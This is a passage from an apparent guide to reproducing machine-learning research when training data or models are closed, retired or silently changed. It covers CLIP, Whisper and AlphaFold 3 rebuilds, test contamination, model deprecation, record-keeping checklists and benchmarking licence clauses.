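3. The platform fetches the image, connects it to the course data and runs the stages, with many courses in parallel.
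4. The platform returns the results and publishes the image, so that other people can rerun or change the experiment.

Having researchers submit programs to run on hidden data also solves the problem of missing code, because everyone who uses the data must leave behind a working program. But it is hard for researchers to debug a program on data they cannot see.

The organisers of PreFer, a 2024 competition, tested teams' code on synthetic data before running it on real data (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*). Teams had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In the survey phase, they developed models on their own computers and submitted the code. Automatic checks ran it on synthetic data with the same structure as the real data. The organisers then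 ran it in a container on data from 395 people whose outcomes the teams had never seen. Each team could submit five times, which limited how far it could tune its model to the hidden outcomes.

The register phase used government records on about six million people. The teams had to work at a secure site, which they could reach only from Europe and a few other countries. The site had no internet access, and teams needed approval to move code in or results out. Because of the access rules and the cost, only 26 of the 45 team members could use the data.

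The standard machine there was a shared desktop server with no GPU and 48 GB of memory, or 128 GB on request. For anything larger, teams used a secure part of the Dutch national supercomputer, where they had to request time five days ahead and queue their jobs. GPU time totaled about 1,200 hours on machines with four A100 GPUs each.

These limits affected which methods the teams tried. One team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, and used about 1,200 hours, roughly the whole allowance. Another extracted features from family and neighbourhood links by hand instead of using a neural network. A third cut down its data. A fourth wanted GPUs but never produced a valid entry, mainly because the system was complicated to use. A fifth used about 4,000 hours to train a model from scratch on the records, but only after the deadline, when more time was available.

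The winning register model was an ensemble of decision trees, with an F1 score of 0.59. The fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories both reached 0.57. This is weak evidence that simple methods are as good as large models, because the hardware limited the large models. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold with more computing power.

Anyone planning a reproduction at such a site should therefore ask about memory, GPUs and software before applying. A program that downloads weights when it starts will fail there, and so will the news classifier, which needs an API. It also makes sense to start with a sample, because the winning model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people, although four million were available for training. The researcher should do every comparison inside the site, since PreFer's rules did not allow anyone to export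 predictions about individuals.

### CLIP's image-text pairs

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learns to match images with captions. OpenAI released the weights but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that most people who rebuild CLIP use the LAION datasets instead.

LAION started from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and kept the image-text pairs that one of OpenAI's released CLIP models scored as a good match. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that the substitute dataset therefore depends on the original model. Training on LAION shows that other people can train a model like CLIP, but not that they could have done so without CLIP.

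For *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained models on LAION-400M, which has about 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion. They used OpenCLIP, an open rewrite of CLIP's training code.

At Meta, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, tried to recover OpenAI's collection rules instead, and called the result MetaCLIP. OpenAI had described its procedure in a few sentences. It searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries came from four sources:

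| Source of queries | Number in the rebuild | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet, a dictionary of concepts | 86,654 | None |
| Single words in Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 uses, as OpenAI stated |
| Two-word phrases in Wikipedia | 100,646 | Guessed |
| Titles of Wikipedia articles | 61,235 | Guessed |

Xu and colleagues guessed the missing cut-offs by first allowing about 100,000 phrases, then filling the remaining places with the most popular Wikipedia titles. OpenAI had ranked titles by search volume, but Xu and colleagues couldn't find those figures, so they used page views from 26 randomly chosen days.

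They then matched the queries against captions from Common Crawl, which left 1.6 billion pairs. About 3% of the queries accounted for roughly 95% of the matches, and the limit of 20,000 corrects for that imbalance. The word "photo" matched 54 million times, so each of those matches has a 20,000 in 54 million chance, or about 1 in 2,700, of getting its pair into the dataset. If the caption also contains a query with only 8,000 matches, the pair is certain to stay.

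This balancing mattered more than the amount of data. A small model correctly classified 65.5% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, when trained on the balanced 400 million pairs, but only 61.9% when trained on all 1.6 billion. Changing the limit to 15,000 or 35,000 made almost no difference on ImageNet.

The next table compares ImageNet accuracy in percent. The models run from the cheapest to train to the most expensive.

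| Model | OpenAI's CLIP | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP, 400M pairs | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 70.8 | |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 75.3 |

With LAION-400M, the shortfall grows from 0.5 points to 2.8 as the model gets larger. Someone who tested the substitute only on the model that takes the least compute would have thought it nearly perfect. That would have been a natural choice, since Xu and colleagues needed 64 GPUs for four days to train that model and 128 GPUs for a month to train the one that takes the most. LAION-2B almost closes the gap, but with more than five times as many pairs as OpenAI used and more than twice as much training.

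ImageNet also gives an incomplete picture. The scores below are for ViT-L/14, again in percent.

| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP, 400M pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 26 tests | 65.7 | 64.5 | 67.1 |
| Car models | 77.8 | 89.5 | 84.7 |
| Aircraft models | 31.3 | 24.7 | 40.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 76.4 | 76.1 | 61.7 |
| Facial expressions | 56.9 | 54.3 | 46.5 |
| Opinions in pictures of text | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.6 |

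MetaCLIP has the best average but does much worse than OpenAI's original model on digits and facial expressions. The gap on facial expressions may be partly because Xu and colleagues blurred faces in the images to protect privacy. Models trained on LAION are strong at finding the image that matches a caption. On one such test, the LAION-2B model put the right image among its first five choices 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's. None of these datasets is better or worse than OpenAI's on every task, so a substitute needs testing on the researcher's own task.

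Knowing the rules used to select a dataset is not enough to reproduce it. Xu and colleagues applied their rules to a different public collection of image-text pairs from the web and selected a billion of them. A ViT-L/14 model trained on these pairs reached 76.7% on ImageNet, compared with 79.0% for one trained on a billion pairs from their own, larger crawl. They suspect that the public collection had left out images with abbreviated web addresses, which good websites often use. They released their code and the number of pairs per query but not the pairs themselves, so anyone who wants the data has to collect it again.

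The latest version is Meta CLIP 2, which Chuang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 as a "worldwide" recipe. *Clipstral* (2026), which describes a new system for images, video and text in many languages, cites it among other models.

### Whisper's speech data

OpenAI released the weights of its speech recogniser Whisper but not the training data or training code. It trained the first version on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. In *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2023) built a replacement called OWSM from 26 existing corpora. These corpora provided 180,000 hours of audio, including 73,000 hours of English speech, compared with 438,000 hours of English speech for Whisper. The corpora are publicly available but not all free, since the Linguistic Data Consortium sells several of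 them.

The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Here are the English results for Whisper medium and the third version of OWSM, which have similar designs.

| Test | Whisper medium | OWSM v3 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| LibriSpeech, harder audiobooks | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Switchboard, phone calls | 19.4 | 17.2 |
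| TED-LIUM, talks | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Common Voice, volunteers' recordings | 11.9 | 14.5 |
| FLEURS, read sentences | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| VoxPopuli, parliamentary speeches | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Wall Street Journal, read news | 2.9 | 13.4 |

The poor Wall Street Journal result came from a formatting problem. The previous version of OWSM had an error rate of only 3.7% on this test. For v3, the team added the Wall Street Journal training recordings, whose transcripts are in capital letters. The model apparently learned to recognise such recordings and transcribed them in capitals, which the scoring counted as errors. Corpora from different sources need a common format before they are combined.

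OWSM's other weaknesses came from its training data. It was trained on about 300 hours of Polish, compared with Whisper's 4,300, and its Polish error rate was 37.0%, compared with Whisper's 6.8%. It also did badly on long recordings, with an error rate of 9.2% on unsegmented talks, compared with 3.8% for Whisper medium.

Later versions improved a lot. *OWSM v3.1* (2024) introduced a new architecture but kept the same amount of data. *OWSM v4* (Peng, Shakeel and colleagues, 2025) then added speech from YODAS, a collection of web recordings. YODAS includes the audio files under a Creative Commons licence, so, unlike a list of links, it does not lose recordings when web pages disappear.

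YODAS first had to be cleaned by realigning the transcripts with the audio, removing recordings with the wrong language label, and discarding those where text and speech matched poorly. This reduced 370,000 hours to 166,000. Without the last step, a model fine-tuned on the recordings got stuck repeating words, and its error rate in English was over 100% on one test.

The table below shows error rates on audiobooks in eight languages. The average for v3 is calculated from its published scores.

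| System | Hours of training data | Average | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 680,000 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| OWSM v3 | 180,000 | 19.1 | 37.0 |
| OWSM v3.1 medium | 180,000 | 15.5 | 25.2 |
| OWSM v4 medium | 320,000 | 9.4 | 11.5 |

OWSM v4 matches Whisper medium on average but is still less accurate in Polish. OpenAI's newer Whisper large-v3, trained on five million hours of audio, has an average error rate of 6.4%. *OWLS*, another open project, trained models with up to 18 billion parameters on up to 360,000 hours of audio.

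Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoASR*, came closer to Whisper's kind of data. They collected three million hours of English audio with transcripts from the web and kept one million. Other speech recognisers, which tend to repeat lines, had produced many of the transcripts. Removing transcripts with repeated lines cut a small model's error rate from 37.2% to 22.7%. Their medium model had an average error rate of 12.8% on 14 tests of short recordings, compared with 12.4% for Whisper's medium model, and 11.0% on long recordings, compared with 10.5%. But they released only identifiers for the recordings, so the dataset will probably shrink as recordings are taken offline.

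### Separating the effect of the data from that of the code

If the original weights are public, the researcher can look for the cause of a low score by comparing three models on the same test:

- the original model
- the rebuilt recipe, trained on the substitute
- the rebuilt recipe, trained on a second dataset

Write S(R, D) for the score that recipe R gets with data D. R₀ and D₀ are the original recipe and data, R₁ is the rebuilt recipe and D₁ is the substitute. The gap between the original model and the rebuild has two parts:

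S(R₀, D₀) − S(R₁, D₁) = [S(R₀, D₀) − S(R₁, D₀)] + [S(R₁, D₀) − S(R₁, D₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the code, and the second is the effect of the data. Both contain S(R₁, D₀), the score of the rebuilt recipe on the original data, which outsiders cannot measure. They can still measure S(R₁, D₁) − S(R₁, D₂), the difference in score between two datasets with the recipe held fixed.

Ngo and colleagues made this comparison for speech. With their own data, their small model averaged an error rate of 13.8% on short recordings, compared with 13.7% for Whisper's small English model. The same recipe with the English part of YODAS did worse at every size they tested, by up to 2.7 points. The code was the same, so the data must explain most of that difference. The near-tie with Whisper also makes a serious bug unlikely.

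OWSM's versions can be compared in the same way, though more roughly. Average error fell by 3.6 points from v3 to v3.1, when the architecture changed and the model grew slightly but the amount of data stayed the same. It fell by another 6.1 points from v3.1 to v4, when the data changed and the settings stayed almost the same. This suggests that v3's smaller dataset accounted for only part of its shortfall.

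Cherti and colleagues reproduced CLIP on different data, using OpenAI's architectures and closely following its training settings, except for larger batches. They tested batch size separately and found that it changed results by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. They concluded that the data probably explain why their models are better at finding images and OpenAI's are better on ImageNet. MetaCLIP's results support this, since it beat OpenAI's model on ImageNet with CLIP's training settings and different data.

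Even so, a good score does not prove that the rebuilt code is right. Suppose the news classifier's authors had released its weights, and it scored 90% on a new set of articles. The rebuilt program scores 86% when trained on one free corpus and 89% when trained on another. Apart from chance, the three-point difference between the two results comes from the data. The remaining one-point gap to the original might come from slightly worse data. But the rebuilt code could also have a bug that lowers the score by three points, partly offset by a second corpus that raises it two points above what the archive would give.

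The comparison cannot show which property of the data matters, because two datasets usually differ in source, filtering and age. It also cannot rule out that the recipe suits one dataset better than another, since the original authors may have tuned their settings to data that nobody else has. If the paper also reports a result on a public dataset, the researcher should reproduce that result first, because it tests the code without substitute data.

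### Test items inside the substitute

A substitute dataset collected from the web may contain test data. Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M for test images by comparing compact image fingerprints. They found matches for 1.0% of ImageNet, 1.1% of the image-retrieval test mentioned above, and 5.2% of ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

If 1.0% of the test items are in the training data, memorising them can raise accuracy by at most 1.0 points, which is more than the 0.2-point gap between OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the LAION-2B version. The actual effect is probably much smaller. When the team removed the matching drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, their ViT-H/14 model's accuracy went from 66.57% to 66.59%. However, they had trained that model on LAION-2B, which may contain other copies, and they describe their check as simple.

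Substitute training data can also give a model an advantage without containing any test items, if it comes from the same corpora as the tests. All eight English tests in the OWSM v3 table come from corpora whose training recordings were part of OWSM's data, whereas OpenAI presented Whisper's results as a test on unfamiliar data. The same problem affects one of the main results for OWSM v4. One version had an average error rate of 7.4% on a public leaderboard, compared with 8.1% for Whisper medium. Seven of the leaderboard's eight tests come from corpora in OWSM's training data, and the OWSM version beat Whisper medium on six of those. On the eighth, a set of company earnings calls, its error rate was 13.9%, compared with 12.4% for Whisper medium.

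The student with the free news corpus would face both problems. Newspapers reprint agency stories, often with a new headline, so articles from the test set could easily turn up in the training data. Searching for long runs of identical words would find these duplicates even when their article numbers differ. The student should remove them from the training set, so that the test stays the same for every system. Outsiders cannot remove duplicates from the original model's training data, so a careful rebuild may score lower than an original that was trained on some of the test data.

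### The shrinking supply of web data

Most of these substitutes come from the open web, and website owners have been closing it to AI developers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that supply text to three public collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. A robots.txt file tells crawling programs which pages to avoid.

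In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these collections came from sites whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5% to 7%. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The sites' terms of service restrict the use of about 45% of C4.

These figures slightly overstate the problem for academics, who mostly rely on Common Crawl. In the part of C4 that comes from the largest sites, 25.9% of the text was off limits to OpenAI's crawlers but only 13.3% to Common Crawl's. Robots.txt is also not legally binding. But the figures stop in April 2024, and Longpre and colleagues expected the restrictions to keep growing.

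Restrictions have increased the most on news sites. Among the largest sites, nearly 45% of the text from news publishers was fully restricted by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. The student could still build a free news corpus from Common Crawl's older snapshots, but would have to decide whether a publisher's later refusal applies to pages collected before it. The corpus would also contain little recent news from many large publishers.

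## Replacing a model that is closed, altered or retired

A free news corpus can replace the archive, but the news classifier also relies on a language model kept on its owner's servers. The options for replacing it depend on whether outsiders could ever use the model and whether they still can.

| Situation | What outsiders can still do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner never let outsiders use the model | Study its published outputs, or build a similar model from the description | Run the original on their own inputs |
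| The owner offers the model only through an API | Run it next to a substitute and save its answers | Make sure that it stays the same |
| The owner has withdrawn the model | Use answers that somebody saved | Tell whether a lower score comes from the replacement or from a mistake in the paper |

### The withdrawal of Codex

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days later. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published on AI Snake Oil that week, counted 96 preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and called this a likely undercount. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access for a limited period. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for the main Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The later date may be when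 the researchers' access ended.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Only 18 used OpenAI models and seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those were complete enough to run. None of the five could be fully reproduced.

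One of the five papers proposed adding extra information to prompts to improve a model's summaries of code. Most of its experiments, including those that measured how much each kind of information helped, used Codex, which is no longer available, so nobody can repeat them. Other experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the paper did not give the exact version. With the version that Angermeir and colleagues chose, the method still slightly beat its baseline on Java code but lost to it on Python and PHP, so a replacement from the same model family was enough to change the conclusion.

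AI Snake Oil also warned that OpenAI kept dated versions of its newer models for only three months. In practice, the company kept the June 2023 version of GPT-4 until October 2026. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It will retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release.

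Methods that use a fine-tuned OpenAI model are harder to reproduce, because the fine-tuned model becomes unavailable when its base model does. Since May 2026, OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, so they cannot retrain the fine-tuned model even while its base model is still available.

### How much research uses retired models

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how much NLP research depends on models like these. They took 74,029 papers published since 2018 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. They used an open-weight language model to list every model run in each paper, then looked up the official retirement dates of the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

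| Closed models from the three companies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The paper used at least one | 20,575 | 100% |
| At least one is deprecated | 14,723 | 71.6% |
| At least one has shut down | 7,067 | 34.3% |
| All of them have shut down | 1,348 | 6.6% |

A model is deprecated once its owner announces its retirement, but it may still work, so the 71.6% overstates how much is already lost. The second and third rows also include papers that used a retired model only for a minor baseline. The last row is the strictest because it includes a paper only if nobody can rerun any of its experiments with the three companies' models through an official service.

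However, these counts are as of 24 June 2026 and are already too low. OpenAI scheduled the remaining versions of GPT-4, which appears in 6,513 of the papers, to close on 23 October, and they are no longer on its November list of upcoming shutdowns. GPT-4o, which appears in 6,502 papers, closes in January.

Dong and colleagues also found that only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Where a paper named only "GPT-4", they used the retirement dates for that whole family of models. Nearly a third of the mentions were too vague for them to do even this.

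The problem extends beyond NLP. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, found 8,931 mentions of language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the owner had retired the model by the time of publication or planned to do so within two years. They treated GPT-4o, the second most common model, as having no retirement date, so this share is now too low as well.

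Researchers also abandon models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trisovic, 2026) found that scientific use of each new generation of models peaks and declines sooner than that of the last, so a researcher choosing a baseline should look up the model's shutdown date before writing any code.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can change while its name stays the same, because many API names are aliases that the owner can point to a newer version at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. All nine companies they studied offered versioned names, but only two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that a response came from the version they had requested.

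The software around the model can change too. A company might revise the model's hidden instructions, add a safety filter, or store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The same model can behave differently on different hosts. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's API does not.

Hosts may also retire the same model on different dates, so a researcher who misses one host's deadline may still be able to use the model on another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days.

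It is hard to tell afterwards how much of a gap such changes explain. One paper that Angermeir and colleagues reran reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other programming languages, but it did not give the exact model version. In 15 reruns with the June 2023 version, the average success rate never exceeded 56%. A different version might explain the drop, but the team also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs, which could have lowered the score.

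Rerunning a fixed set of test inputs can reveal a change while a project is still under way. Closed models often give slightly different answers to the same question, so the researcher needs to run the inputs twice on the first day to measure this variation. Suppose the inputs are 500 articles, and ten answers differ between the two runs. A month later, 40 answers differ from the first run. Random variation alone would rarely produce such an increase, so something has probably changed.

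### What to record

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for papers that use language models. The table below adapts it to the news classifier.

| Record | Example | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, rather than "GPT-4o" | An alias that later points to another model |
| Dates of the runs | 3 to 5 March 2026 | Changes that the owner makes under the same name |
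| Access route | The owner's API or a named cloud host, with web search and memory off | Filters, precision and extra features that differ between services |
| Settings | Temperature (how random the answers are), maximum length, random seed | Default settings that change later |
| Prompts | The full text, with any examples and the code that inserts each article | Small differences in wording or layout |
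| Raw outputs | Every answer as received, with the article's number | Loss of the model, and mistakes in extracting the topic from the answer |
| Repeated runs | Number of runs, mean and spread | Mistaking chance for a change in the model |
| Retirement | The announced date, and what others can use afterwards | Planning a rerun that is no longer possible |

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that prompt formatting alone can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A paper that only paraphrases its prompt may therefore omit a detail that affects the results more than the choice of model does.

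Raw outputs are the only item in the table that replaces part of the lost model. Suppose the classifier uses the model to summarise each article, then assigns a topic to the summary. If the authors publish all 48,000 summaries, other people can retrain and test the second step after the model is gone. They still can't summarise a new article or try a different prompt. The authors would have to check that the archive's licence allows them to publish summaries, and that the model's terms do not ban training on its outputs.

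Dong and colleagues' checklist has entries for the model's retirement date and a plan for afterwards. They compared it with four existing checklists, including those of NeurIPS and ACL, and found that none covers either item. The plan can be to save the outputs, to name an open-weight substitute and report its score, or to state that exact replication will be impossible.

Good records do not guarantee that results can be reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues found no link between naming the exact model version and reproducing the results, but they had only five studies to compare. Once the owner stops serving that version, the version number is mainly useful for identifying which model the researcher has to replace.

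### When an open-weight model can stand in

Whether a substitute works depends on the model's role in the study.

When a study uses a model as a tool and people can check its output, an open-weight model can often do the same job. Dong and colleagues used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to extract model names, then repeated the extraction with a second open model, Qwen3.8. The two agreed 96.7% of the time on average, so the choice of tool probably mattered little.

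If the paper claims that a technique helps language models in general, trying it on an open-weight model is a fair new test. A failure would show that the claim was too broad, though the technique might still have worked with the original model.

If a claim is about a particular closed model, results from another model cannot confirm or refute it. For example, a score from Llama does not show how accurate GPT-4 was.

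While the closed model is still available, the researcher can test a substitute directly:

1. Send the same few hundred validation articles to both models.
2. Compare both sets of answers with the correct topics and with each other. Two models that are each 90% accurate can still disagree on up to 20% of the articles.
3. Adjust the prompt for the open model on the validation articles, since the original authors probably tuned theirs for the closed one.
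4. Run the complete method with each model, and do the same for a simpler version without the paper's new idea.

The last step shows whether the paper's idea works with both models. Suppose the idea is to summarise each article before choosing a topic, and the accuracies are as follows.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| With the summary | 92% | 88% |
| Without the summary | 89% | 85% |
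| Gain | 3 points | 3 points |

The substitute's result misses the reported 92% by four points, but it supports the claim that summarising helps. If the gain had disappeared with the open model, the researcher would have learned that it depends on which model writes the summaries. Without the bottom row, both cases would look like the same failed reproduction.

If the closed model is no longer available, the researcher can still carry out the first two steps with saved outputs. Without them, the researcher can compare a substitute only with the published scores, which it may match for the wrong reasons.

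A researcher who uses an open-weight model should record the exact revision of the weights and the software version, and keep a copy of the files if the licence allows it. People who lack the hardware can rent access to open-weight models, but the host then controls some of the details. Of seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Another host, Replicate, labelled each version with a fingerprint computed from its contents, so users could later check whether the version had changed.

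### Matching openness to the claim

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, turn this idea into a general framework. They argue that how open a model must be depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, and that closed models cause three problems:

- **Versioning.** Outsiders cannot be sure that today's model is the one that produced earlier results.
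- **Credit assignment.** A closed product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so outsiders cannot tell which part deserves credit for a result.
- **Information restriction.** The owner may return only text, while many tests need the probabilities that the model gave to different answers, or its internal calculations.

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
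|---|---|---|
| Show that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if credit assignment is solved too | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

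Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that both keeps old versions available and gives trustworthy assurances that those versions stay the same. They therefore consider closed models unsuitable in practice for most research of the kinds in the last four rows.

The biomedical survey is a good test of the second row. Wolfrath and colleagues extracted model names with a version of GPT-4o that closes in January 2027, about four months after their paper appeared. Nobody will then be able to rerun the extraction through OpenAI's standard API. But the closed model was good enough by the framework's standard, because Wolfrath and colleagues draw no conclusions about GPT-4o's abilities and anyone can compare its output with the public abstracts. Checking takes a lot of work, though. Two people reviewed 50 of the 61,077 abstracts and measured an accuracy of 96.2%, so most of the output remains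 unchecked.

Performance claims, in the third row, are harder to judge. The framework's warning against relying on the 79.9% for code translation is correct, but the same warning applies to a study of a program that uses an OpenAI model to sort lines in software logs. When Angermeir and colleagues ran that program 30 times, 25 of the 32 original scores they checked fell within the range of their reruns, and most of the others were close. The framework can therefore be used to identify results that lack a guarantee, but not to predict that they will fail.

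Reviewers could apply the framework more or less strictly. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject a paper that draws conclusions from closed models without justifying them. Dong and colleagues do not want reviewers to reject papers for missing items on their checklist, partly because they worry about researchers with little money. Reviewers could meet both concerns by objecting to overly broad conclusions and leaving the choice of model to the authors.

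Baltes and colleagues offer a more practical remedy in their guidelines, which recommend that studies include an open model as a baseline. Suppose the news classifier's paper had reported 92% with a closed model and 88% with an open one. Years later, a researcher who gets 88% with the same open model knows that the data, prompts and scoring are probably right. If a new closed model then scores 84%, the model is the likely cause of the gap, although the open baseline cannot confirm the original 92%.

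### AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds

When a closed model is important enough, other groups may rebuild it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the DNA, RNA and small molecules that attach to them, which makes it useful for designing drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code. Other scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions. The website offered only a short list of small molecules, so they could not test most potential drugs.

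*Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but it published the AlphaFold 3 paper without it. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. In November 2024 it published the code for running the model and let academics apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only. It did not release the training code, so academics could rerun the model but not retrain it with DeepMind's own program.

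By then, several groups were rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the paper. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, ByteDance released Protenix that autumn, and a group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November. The OpenFold consortium released a preview of OpenFold3 in October 2025.

The rebuilds came close to the original on some tests. PoseBusters, a common test, measures how often a model places a small molecule within two ångströms of its true position on a protein. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 succeeded in 77% of cases, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The test has 428 cases, so the difference is about four molecules and could easily be chance. The MIT group reported that Boltz-1 was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In early 2026 ByteDance reported that a new version of Protenix beat AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks, with training data from the same period and a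 model of similar size.

A rebuilt model and the original can have similar scores and share a weakness that the scores don't show. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on about 2,600 structures published after the models' training cutoff. All four did much worse on structures unlike their training data. If a rebuild matches the original on familiar structures, the match may therefore reflect memorisation.

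These groups had an advantage over the people who rebuilt CLIP and Whisper because AlphaFold 3 learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, and its paper described the architecture and training in detail. With both available, several groups reached similar accuracy within months, though they did not always copy the method exactly. Chai-1, for example, adds information from a language model trained on protein sequences, so its score is weak evidence that the original method works as described.

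As of 2026, scientists and companies can choose between several open models that are roughly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. But in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a more accurate successor, IsoDDE, and published its results without releasing the model or fully describing the method. Anyone who wants to rebuild IsoDDE has much less to work from than the groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3.

### Checking a result and reproducing a method

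Researchers can sometimes check a result without access to the system that produced it. For example, 3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that a set of conditions, each involving up to three variables, all hold. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm.

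OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They did not need OpenAI's model, because the proof contains everything needed to check whether the theorem is true. The mathematics is therefore fully reproducible, and anyone can also write a program from the algorithm.

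The discovery is not reproducible in the same way. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Outsiders can't run that model on the same problem to see how often it succeeds, what it costs, or which instructions it needs. Models from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which suggests that the success was not just luck, but a second success by a different system does not reproduce the first system's method.

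A reader can check a theorem proved by a model from the proof alone. To check a claim such as "this model can solve open problems without help", the reader needs access to the model or, at least, complete records of its attempts. The failed attempts matter as much as the successful one, because a system that solves half the problems it tries is very different from one that solves one in a thousand.

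Most results in machine learning are harder to check than a proof. A laboratory can test a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3, but the experiment may take months and covers only that structure. A reader can compare any of the news classifier's 8,000 saved labels with its article and recompute the reported 92%. But the reader needs a working copy of the classifier, including the language model behind the API, to find out how well it sorts next month's news.

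## Working within licences, trial accounts and limited GPUs

The researcher has to accept a contract to run the news classifier's language model or a paid alternative. The contract may limit what they can test, publish or train.

### Benchmarking clauses

Benchmarking clauses go back to the early 1980s, when David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin compared several database programs and published the results with the products' names. Oracle's program was very slow. Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002) reports DeWitt's memory that Larry Ellison of Oracle phoned DeWitt's department head and said, "You have to fire this guy". The university refused, but database companies soon began to forbid customers to publish performance figures. By 2003, Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase all had a "DeWitt clause" in their licences, according to Moran's *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause*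 (2003).

DeWitt writes in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that companies fixed the weaknesses the comparison exposed, and that the large differences between products gradually disappeared. But the complaints made the researchers cautious. They tested only one system with each of their next two benchmarks, so vendors could ignore the results, and neither benchmark caught on. DeWitt later called this caution a mistake.

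Some companies have since relaxed their terms. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) announced that the company was dropping its clause and urged others to do the same. *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes a term from Amazon's cloud agreement that instead lets Amazon retaliate by testing a customer's products and publishing the results, even if the customer's own terms forbid it.

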